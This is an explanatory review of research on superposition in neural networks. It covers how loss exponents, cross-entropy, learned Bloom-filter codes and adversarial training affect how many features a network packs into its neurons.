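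Guo and colleagues trained only on squared error and list other losses as untested. A rough extension of their argument to a loss exponent q above 2 leaves the critical width on the order of k log(n/k), because errors on a rare feature still occur at a rate proportional to p whether the network drops the feature or represents it imperfectly. But above the critical width, the loss would fall with width m as m^(−q/2) instead of 1/m. With q = 4, doubling the width would cut the loss to about a quarter instead of a half.

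## Loss exponents above two: computing more functions than there are neurons

The models discussed so far mostly store features and read them back, but layers in real networks also compute functions of their features. Researchers say a layer computes in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons among the functions. The main evidence that a loss exponent above 2 can produce this comes from one small network, studied in three versions in 2025 and 2026. The network seemed to compute in superposition in the first study, but the second showed that it did not. In the third, changing the exponent apparently made it do so.

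### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built the first version as a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network had 100 input features, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1. For every feature x, it had to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, supplied the x, leaving 50 ReLU neurons to supply 100 ReLU functions. The network was trained with squared error loss.

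An obvious solution gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this and handled all 100 features about equally well, with several neurons contributing to each. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They hesitated to call it superposition because superposition depends on sparse inputs, and they suspected that their network depended on sparsity less than a network in superposition would.

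The residual connection turned out to be responsible, as Jai, Sara and colleagues showed in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025). Braun and colleagues had placed the features along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Two such directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the residual connection added a little of every active feature to every other feature's output. The neurons therefore had to correct this mixing as well as compute the ReLUs. In effect, their target for feature i was

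ReLU(xᵢ) + (sum over all features j of Mᵢⱼxⱼ),

where the matrix M describes the mixing.

Writing the target this way let Jai and colleagues vary M without changing the ReLU task. The naive solution has a squared error of 0.083 per feature, after division by the firing probability, and the original network reached about 0.06. This advantage disappeared when they set M to zero. As they increased M from zero, the loss at first fell almost linearly. To test whether M only helped training find a good solution, they trained a network with mixing and then continued training without it. The loss immediately rose to the naive level or above.

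A rough calculation, not taken from the post, suggests why extra noise in the target makes the task easier. ReLU(x) is the sum of a linear part, x/2, and |x|/2. With 100 inputs, 50 neurons can reproduce the linear part in only 50 perpendicular directions. Without mixing, ignoring any direction adds the same amount to the loss. With mixing, M cancels much of x/2 in some directions, and the network can ignore those. For the original embedding, this would cut the linear part's contribution to the loss from 0.042 to about 0.015, and the total loss to just under 0.06. It also fits another finding in the post, that the neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions where M was positive.

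### Changing the exponent

One reply to the post argued that squared error is a poor way to elicit computation in superposition because it scores how close many continuous outputs are to their targets. Among other changes, the reply suggested a loss that penalizes outlier errors more. In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reported on a network trained with such a loss. Heimersheim had also worked on both earlier studies.

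They removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero, and let the 50 neurons, which had no biases, act directly on the 100 inputs. The target for each feature was now ReLU(x). Each feature fired with probability p = 0.02, so on average k = 2 fired at once, with values drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They then trained networks with loss exponents of 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8.

The network ignored half of the features only at q = 2. At every higher exponent tested, it handled all 100 about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured this with the coefficient of variation of the per-feature squared error, the standard deviation across features divided by the mean. The coefficient is exactly 1 if half the features have no error and the other half all have the same error. It was 0.999 at q = 2 and between 0.028 and 0.046 at the five higher exponents, where it differed by at most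 0.003 between random starting points. The change therefore happens somewhere between 2 and 2.5, and raising the exponent further has little effect on how evenly the error is spread.

Error spread evenly across features is only indirect evidence that features share neurons. A network that always outputs zero has perfectly even error, and the 2025 network also treated its features alike. The plots of per-feature error also cover only inputs on which that feature is positive, so they leave out leakage, the interference that an active feature causes in the outputs of absent ones.

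The full fourth-power loss does include leakage. The table compares several networks on it, with the trained network set to 1.

| Network | Fourth-power loss |
|---|---|
| Random network | 56 |
| One neuron each for half the features | 28 |
| The same, with a constant offset for the ignored features | 26 |
| Trained with q = 4 | 1 |

The offset substitutes for the missing biases and makes this the strongest baseline without superposition. A network that ignored all 100 features would also have a loss of 56, because ignoring half of them gives a loss of 28. Since M is zero, the advantage over these baselines can't come from mixing.

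### A codeword for each feature

In the network trained with q = 4, each feature has large positive weights, averaging 0.34, into five to seven of the 50 neurons and slightly negative weights, about −0.02, into the rest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the set of neurons with large weights the feature's codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so the features are spread almost evenly across the neurons.

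When a feature has a positive value, the neurons in its codeword become active and the ReLU sets the others to zero. A negative value turns the codeword's neurons off and leaves the others only weakly active. The output weights then decode the feature from the pattern of active neurons. They are almost proportional (cosine similarity 0.996) to the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them.

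Two codewords can share neurons, which causes interference. Suppose each codeword has five neurons and the readout averages over them. If a feature fires at strength 1 and shares one neuron with an absent feature, the absent feature's estimate is 0.2. If they share two, the estimate is 0.4, and the fourth power of the error is 16 times as large.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this description in two ways. In the swap test, they took the activation values that one feature produced on its codeword and placed them on another feature's codeword of the same length. The second feature had the largest output in every case, so the choice of neurons, not their exact activation values, determines which feature has the largest output.

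They also rebuilt the network from very few numbers. They kept the trained codewords but replaced all the large input weights with one value and all the small ones with another. For the output weights they used the pseudoinverse multiplied by a third number. With the best choice of these three numbers, the loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. They then replaced the codewords too, with artificial ones of five neurons each:

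| Artificial codewords | As generated | After reducing overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 | 1.36 |
| Random, with every neuron in equally many codewords | 1.67 | 1.12 |

To make the overlaps between codewords more uniform, they repeatedly swapped neurons between two codewords and kept each swap unless it increased the sum, over all pairs, of the squared number of shared neurons. Swaps change neither the length of any codeword nor the number of codewords that use each neuron, so the average number of neurons shared by a pair stays the same, at about 0.45 for the codes in the second row. The sum of squares is lowest when no pair shares more than one neuron. Making the overlaps more uniform cut the loss by about a third.

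The large input weights are not all equal, and this variation is only partly explained. Forcing them to be equal accounts for part of the remaining gap. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which explains about two thirds of the variation. But the best weights varied almost as much for an artificial code in which every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords, so compensating for differences in codeword membership can't be the whole reason.

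### Why the outputs are too small

When one feature is active with a positive value, the trained network's output for it averages only 0.81 times the correct value, with almost no difference between features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this underestimation to leakage. Shrinking every output reduces the interference on the 98 or so absent features but adds a small error on the active ones.

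A direct calculation gives nearly the same number. Suppose one feature fires at strength 1 and the network outputs d for it, with the same d for every feature. The table of outputs for the 100 features has rank at most 50, so the squared leakage into the other 99 outputs adds up to at least d² on average. If the leakage were spread perfectly evenly, each absent feature would have a false output of about d/10, and the loss for exponent q would be

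(1 − d)^q + 99 × (d/√99)^q.

The table gives the value of d that minimises this loss and compares the result with the naive network, whose average loss on the same inputs is 0.5 for every exponent.

| Loss exponent q | Best output d | Naive loss divided by loss with even leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.68 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 89 |
| 6 | 0.86 | about 10,000 |

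The predicted output of 0.82 at q = 4 is close to the measured 0.81. The predicted advantage of 89 is about three times the measured 28. This gap is unsurprising because real codewords cannot spread leakage perfectly evenly, and two or more features often fire together.

Which network does better depends on the exponent. With d at 0.81, the shortfall and the leakage together give the network that shares its neurons a squared error of at least 0.69 on these inputs. That is at least 38% worse than the average of 0.5 for the naive network, which ignores half of its features. The sharing network still has a lower fourth-power loss because its errors are many and small.

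### How strong is the evidence for shared computation?

The swap test and the artificial codes provide much of the evidence that the error statistics lack. The swap test is an intervention, so it shows that the readout depends on the codewords, not just that the weights resemble them. But it covers only one active feature at a time and checks only which output is largest. The rebuilt networks are a more demanding test because their loss is measured over the full range of inputs, including those on which codewords collide. A network built from the proposed mechanism and little else performs almost as well as the trained one, so the mechanism is enough to explain most of the performance.

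"Computation" may not be the right word for what the fourth-power network does. It has 100 inputs and 50 neurons, so it would have to pack its features even if it only stored them. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies networks that compute logical functions, raises a related objection to earlier small models, arguing that a hidden layer smaller than the input makes it hard to distinguish computation in superposition from compressed computation. The neurons here do compute something, because they remove negative inputs. But every feature needs the same simple operation, and much of the difficulty is in fitting 100 values through 50 neurons and separating them again.

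Checks at other sizes are limited. Putting back the 1,000-dimensional random embedding, without the residual connection, changed almost nothing, and the codeword lengths, the loss of the three-number description and the error statistics stayed the same. With an embedding of only 50 dimensions, the error's coefficient of variation rose to 0.20, so the error was less even but still far from that of the naive solution. In a network with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and a 500-dimensional embedding, the coefficient of variation was 0.06. For these last two networks, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked only the evenness of the error, not the codewords, and they describe the results as indications. All of these networks had two features per neuron.

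An informal write-up, *How a 10-Neuron Network Serves 100 Features*, tested ten features per neuron with the same p and exponent. The trained network beat the naive one on 90 of the 100 features. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the naive network ignores exactly 90 features and any partial estimate of them is an improvement. The reported mean squared error of 0.074, compared with 0.15 for the naive network, is also too low to include leakage.

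### What the tie at squared error leaves open

The rank argument shows that packing and dropping have the same squared error in a linear network, which puts the boundary at q = 2. It also applies to this ReLU network if only one feature fires at a time. When that feature is positive, doubling it doubles every hidden activation and every output, so the network acts as a linear map through 50 neurons. No network of this design can then have a lower squared error than the naive one, but many can equal it, including ones that use codewords, if the input weights are never negative and the output weights are their pseudoinverse.

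This explains the start of the table above, where sharing neurons ties with dropping features at q = 2 and wins at any higher exponent. But squared error consistently led to the naive solution here, whereas a tie should let training end almost anywhere, as it did in the linear autoencoders that Linda and Phil trained.

Inputs with several active features are part of the explanation. At p = 0.02, about 69% of the inputs with any active feature have at least two. If a positive and a negative feature share a neuron, they partly cancel before the ReLU, which weakens the positive feature's signal. This doesn't happen when each feature has its own neuron. By a rough estimate, a code as widely shared as the learned one would have 5 to 10% more squared error than the naive solution, even with the best output weights for single features.

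That can't be the whole explanation, because another form of sharing avoids most of the added error. If 50 pairs of features each share one neuron, with equal weights, the squared error is about 0.25% lower than for the naive solution, because collisions between two positive features reduce the error slightly more than cancellations increase it. The error would also be the same for every feature. Two very different arrangements therefore have nearly the same squared error, and the preference for dedicated neurons may come from the starting weights or the optimiser. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not vary either to test this.

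An exponent above 2 is also not always necessary, since a loss closely related to squared error worked in at least one case. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a forum post, describes networks trained to compute the logical AND of every pair of inputs, each of which was 0 or 1. The loss was root-mean-square error, which ranks networks in the same way as squared error if the root is applied to the overall average. With few inputs equal to 1 at once, every neuron in the trained networks helped to compute every output.

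The post's training scheme may explain the difference. For most pairs, neither input is active and the correct output is zero. The loss gave extra weight to the rare cases, so that pairs with zero, one and two active inputs contributed equally. This greatly increased the penalty for missing a rare output relative to the penalty for small false outputs elsewhere, as a higher exponent also does. The targets were different too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting. When more inputs were active at once, the networks learned cruder solutions.

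### Constructions with a small error on every output

Most theoretical work on computation in superposition sets a stricter standard than low average loss. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) counts a feature as represented only if a linear readout estimates it to within ε on every permitted input. The paper contrasts this with the standard implicit in the 2022 ReLU model, a small expected squared error summed over all features.

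Dropping a rare feature adds little to the expected squared error. A stricter standard requires every output to be within ε of its correct value. When ε is below one half, dropping any feature violates this standard, because no constant output is within ε of both 0 and 1. A loss with a very high exponent comes close to imposing the same requirement.

Hänni and colleagues show that networks can meet it with few neurons. Their main task is also to compute the AND of every pair among n features that are each 0 or 1, when only a small, fixed number can be 1 at once. An obvious network uses one neuron per pair, or about n²/2 neurons. In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it is active only if at least two features in its subset are present. To compute the AND of features i and j, the readout averages all the neurons that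 read both. If only i is present, a third feature may still activate a small fraction of these neurons, but the average stays close to zero. For a fixed ε, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of log n.

This construction also uses sparse binary codewords, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say their trained network appears to be an instance of it. They call the match only suggestive, because their features are continuous and their task is different. The construction also computes each pairwise AND in the neurons that two codewords share, whereas shared neurons in the ReLU network only cause interference, and reducing the largest overlaps improves the result. Nor do the construction's formulas apply at this size, because they give the probability that a neuron reads a given feature as log²n/√m, which is about 3 for 100 features and 50 neurons.

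*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) describes a construction that is closer to the learned code in this respect. For features that affect few outputs, the construction gives each output its own random codeword and routes the relevant inputs to that codeword, so overlaps between codewords are pure noise. The ReLU task fits this case because each input affects exactly one output.

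Their standard is stricter still, because the outputs must be exactly right. Every correct value is 0 or 1, so if the noise stays below a safe limit, a few further ReLU steps can round values near 0 to 0 and values near 1 to 1. With at most two active inputs, their networks compute n′ chosen ANDs with about √n′ log n′ neurons. They also prove that any network design with a fixed number of bits per weight needs at least on the order of √(n′ log n′) neurons, so none can do much better. This lower bound holds even if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as the fraction is below one half.

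The lower bound comes from counting how many different sets of ANDs the same design must be able to compute with different weights, so it does not limit the ReLU network, which has a single fixed task. But the way the bound counts errors contrasts usefully with the loss exponent. On the data from the fourth-power experiment, the naive network is exactly right on about 60% of inputs, those where no ignored feature is positive. The network with codewords is slightly wrong on almost every input where anything fires. The naive network therefore does better if we count the inputs with an error, but far worse if we measure the size of the errors.

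Rounding could close this gap if the features were binary, but they are continuous, so any value between 0 and 1 may be correct and a small error looks the same as a slightly different input. The fourth-power network can therefore only keep its errors small, and in a deeper network they could build up from layer to layer.

Hänni and colleagues face the same problem even with binary features, because small errors can grow exponentially with depth. They add an error-correction layer after each layer of computation to reduce the interference. This lets deep networks compute circuits wider than the networks themselves, using about n^(2/3) neurons per layer for a circuit of width n, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on sparsity. These results hold for all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list as open questions whether training a deeper network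 would still produce superposition and whether anything like the correction layers would appear.

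## Cross-entropy and codes that accept rare errors

Every output of the fourth-power network had to be the right number, so any interference that reached an output counted as an error. A language model's task is more forgiving. At each position in a text, it scores every token (a word or part of a word) in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and its training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the differences between these scores.

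### How cross-entropy weighs interference

The last step of a language model, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the correct token's probability, measured in nats. If there is only one wrong token and its score is g below the correct token's, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−g)).

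| Wrong token's score, relative to the correct one | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 10 below | 0.00005 |
| 5 below | 0.007 |
| 2 below | 0.13 |
| equal | 0.69 |
| 5 above | 5.01 |
| 10 above | 10.00 |

Interference that raises the wrong score from 10 below the correct score to 5 below it adds almost nothing to the cross-entropy loss, while an equal rise from a tie to 5 above adds 4.3 nats.

This curve is a smoothed ReLU, so cross-entropy contains a threshold like the one in the small ReLU model's readout. The threshold is the correct token's score, so it varies with the input. When a wrong token's score is well above the threshold, the loss grows linearly with the error, more slowly than squared error would. The gradient with respect to that score equals the wrong token's probability, which can't exceed 1. Cross-entropy therefore tolerates small interference, as a loss with a high exponent does,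 but penalizes very large errors less than that loss would.

Small contributions from wrong tokens still add up over a large vocabulary. If 50,000 wrong tokens each have a logit 10 below the correct token's, the loss is 1.2 nats. If the gap is 15, the loss is 0.015 nats.

Suppose a token's score is 15 times the overlap between its direction and the correct token's. With 50,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, typical overlaps are about 0.03 and the loss is 0.017. Adding a single token with an overlap of 0.8 raises the loss to 0.065, so that token adds almost three times as much loss as all the others together. A token with an overlap of −0.8 would add almost no loss. Because the loss depends on the exponential of each score, the few largest positive overlaps account for a far larger share of the loss than of the mean squared overlap.

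### Extra tokens and missing tokens

Many contexts have several plausible continuations, and the average loss over a large body of text depends on how closely the model's probabilities match the frequencies of those continuations. If ten tokens are equally likely, the lowest possible average loss is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and the model reaches it by giving each of them a probability of 10%.

If one false token gets an equal share, all eleven tokens have a probability of 1/11 and the loss rises by ln(11/10), about 0.095 nats. If the model gives one of the true tokens too little probability and divides the rest among the other nine, the increase depends on how little that token gets. The table lists the increase in cross-entropy and the squared error on the probabilities for each mistake.

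| Mistake | Rise in cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One false token gets an equal share | 0.095 | 0.0091 |
| One true token falls to 1% | 0.14 | 0.0090 |
| One true token falls to 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.0109 |
| One true token falls to one in a million | 1.06 | 0.0111 |

Squared error hardly distinguishes the four cases. Under cross-entropy, the loss from a missing token has no upper limit, but it grows slowly, by about 0.69 nats for each further thousandfold drop in probability. A true token only has to fall to about 1.75% to add as much loss as a completely false one.

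A false token adds little to the loss here because ten true tokens share the probability. With k true tokens, it adds ln((k + 1)/k), or roughly 1/k. With only one true token, it adds 0.69 nats.

### A network that learned a Bloom filter

A Bloom filter is a compact way to store a set of items, and its errors have the same asymmetry. It keeps a row of bits that all start at 0. Each possible item has a fixed selection of positions in the row, called its hash, and adding the item sets those bits to 1. The filter accepts an item as part of the set if all its bits are 1. It always accepts items that belong to the set, but occasionally it also accepts one that doesn't, because items in the set have already set all its bits to 1.

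In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a small network that appears to use this method. Each input was a random set of k different tokens, each with a random positive strength. The network had to give every token in the set the same probability and all other tokens zero, whatever the strengths. The vocabulary had many more tokens than the residual stream, the vector that carries the network's activations from input to output, had dimensions. A single layer of ReLU neurons took this vector as input and added its output back to it. The training loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is cross-entropy minus the constant ln k.

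The trained input weights fell into two clearly separate groups. Each token's pattern of large and small weights forms a sparse binary hash, much like the codewords learned under the fourth-power loss. The negative output weights were in exactly the same places as the large input weights.

Gibson explains the mechanism with a hand-built version that works in three steps:

1. Each active token adds its strength to the positions in its hash. Some positions receive contributions from several tokens, so the totals vary widely.
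2. The ReLU neurons subtract the excess and bring every occupied position to the same level. The vector then records which positions are occupied, without the strengths.
3. The score of each token is the sum over the positions in its hash. Every token in the set has the maximum score, because all its positions are occupied. A token outside the set has a lower score unless the others have covered its whole hash.

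In this construction, a false token's score can equal those of the true tokens but never exceed them, so the loss it adds stays at ln((k + 1)/k). Without the second step, a position shared by several strong tokens could push a false token's score above those of weak true tokens.

The trained network behaved much as this account predicts. On most test sets, it gave nearly all the probability to the correct tokens, in nearly equal shares. On a few, the correct tokens' total probability was lower and formed a separate cluster. In the failures that Gibson examined, an incorrect token's hash was completely covered, and the network included that token alongside the correct ones, with about the same probability. When Gibson supplied more tokens than the network had trained on, the network still divided the probability evenly among them, so k was a soft limit.

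Near misses were more common on inputs with a false positive. A false positive is most likely when the active tokens occupy unusually many positions, which also brings other tokens close to full coverage. Tokens with only one uncovered position got smaller shares of the probability, and these shares were very similar to one another.

Contrary to the usual view, overlap among the active tokens' hashes helps for a given input, because the hashes then occupy fewer positions, which makes false positives less likely. Heavy overlap across the whole vocabulary would still be harmful, since it would make tokens hard to tell apart.

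### Why the code can be narrow

The standard analysis of Bloom filters gives the width. Suppose the vector has m positions, each hash contains c of them at random, and k tokens are active. A given position stays empty with probability of about e^(−kc/m). Another token's whole hash is covered with probability

(1 − e^(−kc/m))^c.

For a fixed m, this is lowest when about half the positions are occupied, and it then equals 2^(−c). With n tokens in the vocabulary, the expected number of false positives per input is about n × 2^(−c). To keep this below δ, the code needs c = log₂(n/δ) positions per hash and a width of

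m ≈ 1.44 k log₂(n/δ).

With 50,000 tokens, ten of them active, a code that fails on 1% of inputs requires about 320 dimensions. Reducing the failure rate to 0.01% requires only about 100 more, because each additional position in a token's hash halves the chance that other tokens cover the whole hash.

A code that stores features along nearly perpendicular directions and reads them linearly improves much more slowly with width. Its mean squared interference falls as 1/m, so a hundredfold reduction takes a hundred times the width. To bound every error, a linear readout needs a width almost proportional to k² instead of k.

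The Bloom filter avoids that drawback by making no error on most inputs and a large error on a few. Under cross-entropy, adding a false eleventh token to ten correct ones on 1% of inputs raises the average loss by about 0.001 nats. A rule that counted only the largest error on any input would not reflect the code's accuracy on the other 99%.

The discrete targets matter as well as the loss. The network only has to identify which tokens are active, so it can discard their strengths and round away most of the noise, whereas the fourth-power network had to return a continuous value. Gibson argues that this restriction is less serious than it looks, because a network can make the scores of the selected tokens much higher than the rest and then adjust their relative probabilities using a few extra dimensions, the number of which doesn't depend on vocabulary size. Networks trained on this harder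 task learned the same kind of hidden layer. But Gibson reports no comparison with squared error, so the experiment can't separate the effect of cross-entropy from that of the task.

### What remains unexplained

Gibson's account of the trained weights is incomplete. The large weights vary in size, whereas the construction uses a single value. When Gibson estimated the true tokens' scores from the large weights alone, the estimates were nearly equal, but they implied a less accurate network than the trained one. Contributions from positions outside each hash may explain some of the difference. The gap between a full match and a near miss is large enough to explain why most inputs produce no false positive, but not why the true tokens' probabilities are so close to uniform.

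Gibson also leaves open how many positions the learned hashes contain as the network grows, and whether anyone can prove that the trained network is a Bloom filter. There is no evidence that language models use one, but the result makes it less surprising that a model such as GPT-2, with far fewer dimensions than tokens, can produce accurate probabilities.

Earlier work cited by Gibson had already shown that such probabilities are possible. Given random token directions and a random set of tokens, its method calculates a hidden vector that gives every token in the set the same score and, with high probability, gives all other tokens lower scores. Gibson doubts that a trained network performs this calculation, which requires an exact matrix inverse that changes with the input.

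A narrow output layer can also make learning harder, so training may not find a code with low cross-entropy even when one exists. Cross-entropy produces a correction for each of the n scores, but only m numbers pass back to the rest of the network. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) estimates that 95 to 99% of the training signal is lost at this step, with part of the useful signal turning into something like random noise. In controlled experiments, even trivial patterns became difficult to learn as the vocabulary grew. The effect also slowed the training of language models with two billion parameters.

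### A loss that scores only the target

An informal experiment posted on LessWrong removed the penalty on false outputs. The model was linear, with 100 features and two dimensions. Each training input had one target feature with a strength between 0 and 1. In the main run, each of the other 99 features was present with probability 0.95, at a strength of at most 0.1. The loss was the squared error of the target's output alone, so the other 99 outputs could take any value.

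The model gave all 100 features a direction. When the experimenters activated the features one at a time, the correct output was the largest for 31 of them. Most of the space was so crowded that a neighbouring feature with a slightly longer direction could produce a larger output than the correct one. When training also presented features one at a time, the correct output was the largest for more than 50.

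The experimenters concluded that superposition does not always require a nonlinearity. They thought the ReLU in the 2022 model reduces the penalty for interference but doesn't help identify the largest output. They acknowledged that their loss contains an implied selection step, which they called a "covert non-linearity", but thought it was still fair to call the model linear.

One commenter objected that ignoring the inactive features makes the task much too easy. A network has to store features and also read them with little interference, and researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found similar losses unrealistic for this reason. The experimenters agreed that the setting differed from the 2022 one and that the experiment worked because they selected the target. They replied that real networks might be able to handle a lot of interference effectively.

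The case where only the target fires supports the objection. The loss is then zero whenever every direction has length one, even if all 100 directions are identical. Identical directions would give identical outputs, which couldn't show which feature had fired. Since the loss doesn't push the features apart, any separation must come from the starting weights. When other features also fire, they interfere with the target's output, so the loss puts some pressure on the directions to spread.

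The experimenters were partly motivated by cross-entropy, which also uses only the probability of the correct answer. But the denominator of that probability includes the scores of all the other answers. If all 100 directions were identical, cross-entropy would be ln 100, or 4.6 nats, the same as for guessing, so a low cross-entropy requires the features to be distinguishable.

How many dimensions this takes depends on how large the scores can be. For 100 evenly spaced unit directions in a plane, the overlap between neighbours is 0.998. To put the correct score 5 above its neighbours', the model would have to multiply all the scores by about 2,500. With ten directions, a factor of about 26 is enough. When there is a single correct answer, a model trained with cross-entropy can therefore use fewer dimensions by making its scores larger, but the required scores soon become impractical.

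### Overlaps in language models

The output layer of a language model has one direction for each token, so the overlaps between directions are easy to measure. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treated tokens as features and examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they scaled all directions to length one and calculated the absolute overlap of every pair.

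The mean squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width. The measurements were too noisy to fit with a line. Random directions would give the same proportionality.

Liu and colleagues recorded the mean and variance of the overlaps but not the largest values, which are very hard to infer from the mean square. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 1.25 billion pairs, so if each token had an overlap of 0.9 with one other token, the mean square in a layer of 1,000 dimensions would rise by less than 2%. Yet under cross-entropy, those few pairs could cause most of the interference.

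They also measured the models' loss on four collections of text. They fitted the loss as a constant for each combination of model family and dataset, plus a term that falls as a power of model width. The best-fitting exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that their theory predicts. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for the Chinchilla models.

The link between the two measurements is an approximation. Liu and colleagues consider a final activation that points exactly along the correct token's direction and assume that the wrong tokens' scores are close to zero. Expanding the exponentials gives a loss whose main width-dependent term is the sum of squared overlaps. In the earlier example, where scores were 15 times the overlap, a typical wrong score is about 0.5 and the approximation is good. But a token with an overlap of 0.8 has a score of 12, and the expansion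 underestimates its contribution by a factor of about 2,000. The argument therefore explains 1/m scaling only if close neighbours contribute little to the loss, or if their contribution happens to fall at the same rate.

Wider models also have more layers and far more parameters, so the fit can't isolate the output layer's effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that the losses from limited width and limited depth fall at similar rates because model designers roughly balance the two. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fits support an empirical connection but that its mechanism has yet to be established.

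### Weight decay and superposition

Liu and colleagues varied superposition directly in the small ReLU model with squared error. They used both ordinary weight decay and a negative setting, which pulls each direction towards length one. With 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, strong decay left roughly as many features as dimensions, while the negative setting kept nearly all the features. This method worked for many distributions of feature frequency.

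When the model dropped features, its loss was close to the value expected from their total frequency. If frequency falls with rank as 1/rankᵃ, with a > 1, this loss falls with width m as m^−(a − 1). When the model packed in all the features, its loss fell approximately as 1/m over a wide range of distributions, and was lower than the loss of a model of the same width with less superposition.

Token frequencies in the four text collections followed a power law with an exponent a close to 1. If language models dropped the rarest tokens, their loss would therefore fall very slowly with width, which doesn't match the measured power of 0.91. This mismatch is better evidence for packing than the 1/m scaling of the overlaps, although it relies on applying a formula for squared error to cross-entropy.

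Features in the small model also differed greatly from one another, which the averages did not show. Common features had longer vectors, and when frequencies were not too unequal, their overlaps varied less than those of random vectors. Rare features had larger overlaps. In some runs, their mean squared overlap was close to 1 and hardly fell as width increased, so many of them pointed in almost the same direction. When a exceeded 1.5, the loss fell faster than 1/m, at a rate that depended on a.

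In their 2026 follow-up, Guo and colleagues got the 1/m scaling above their critical width without needing weight decay. In that range, their loss grew roughly as k², whereas Liu and colleagues found it roughly proportional to k. The difference may be because Liu and colleagues' 2025 experiments used unequal frequencies and covered values of k only up to about 7.5.

Language models give every token a vector of substantial length without any special setting. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of strong superposition and suggest that cross-entropy may be the cause. Under squared error, an output of zero for a dropped feature is correct whenever the feature is absent, but under cross-entropy, a token with a score of zero still receives some probability. If the correct token scores 10 and 50,000 others score zero, the others together receive 69% of the probability. The model can reduce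 this share by giving rare tokens vectors that point away from the usual activations, which makes their scores strongly negative.

But this explanation weakens the evidence for superposition. Thousands of rare tokens could have long vectors pointing in the same direction, which would keep their scores low without letting the model tell them apart. A nonzero length shows that a token's direction helps lower the loss, but not that the model can recover the token. Measuring the largest overlaps between token vectors would help distinguish these cases.

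Liu and colleagues also cite nGPT, a language model design that keeps directions at length one and trains faster than usual, and they interpret its success as a benefit of stronger superposition. nGPT changes the architecture but not the loss. The four model families they measured were also all trained on cross-entropy, so comparing them can't show how another loss would have arranged the same tokens. A direct test would train the same language model on two losses and compare the full distribution of overlaps, including the largest.

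## Adversarial training: penalising the worst input instead of the average one

A higher loss exponent gives large errors more weight, but only those that occur on the training data. Adversarial training produces large errors deliberately. Before each update, an attack changes the inputs, within a small fixed limit, in whatever way raises the loss most, and the network trains on the changed inputs. Such attacks can make an image classifier mistake a truck for a car even though a person would still see a truck. Researchers call a network robust if it withstands these attacks.

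Raising the loss exponent and adversarial training both emphasise the largest errors, but in small models they had opposite effects on features. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried led their network to handle all 100 features instead of half, whereas adversarial training led networks to represent fewer features.

### Errors from omission and errors from interference

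A possible explanation is that the largest errors have different causes on ordinary and attacked inputs. On ordinary sparse data, few features fire at once and interference is usually small, so the largest error typically occurs when a dropped feature fires. A higher exponent penalises this error heavily, which favours packing. An attack, however, can change the strengths of all features at once. Each change is tiny, but because the features overlap, the changes can all push one output in the same direction. The largest error is then interference, which the network can reduce by dropping features. Existing experiments test only parts of this hypothesis.

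The arithmetic at least makes it plausible. Suppose a layer has 10,000 features with random unit directions in 1,000 dimensions, and ten features fire at strength 1. The input is then a list of 10,000 strengths, and its length as a vector is √10, or 3.16. Let the attack change it by a vector of up to 10% of that length, 0.316. For the simple inner-product readout, direct calculation gives these shifts in the estimate of a single feature:

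| Change to the input | Shift in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Random noise, features packed | 0.01 |
| Attack, feature with a dimension to itself | 0.32 |
| Attack, features packed | 1.0 |

The attack on the packed layer changes a typical feature's strength by only about 0.003, yet the shift is as large as if the target feature had fired at full strength. About 0.1 of that shift comes from changing the target feature's own strength, and 0.9 comes from changing all the other features.

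In general, the largest possible shift is the size of the attack times the square root of the feature's summed squared overlaps, including its overlap with itself. For n unit directions in m dimensions, that sum averages at least n/m across features, however the network arranges them. The network can bring the average below n/m by dropping or shortening directions, but not by making the overlaps more uniform, which helped under the fourth-power loss.

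If the attack limits the change to each input value instead of the length of the whole change, the shift depends on the sum of the absolute overlaps. This follows from the pairing of norms described in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023). Training against this attack therefore favours concentrated overlaps, as a loss exponent of 1 does.

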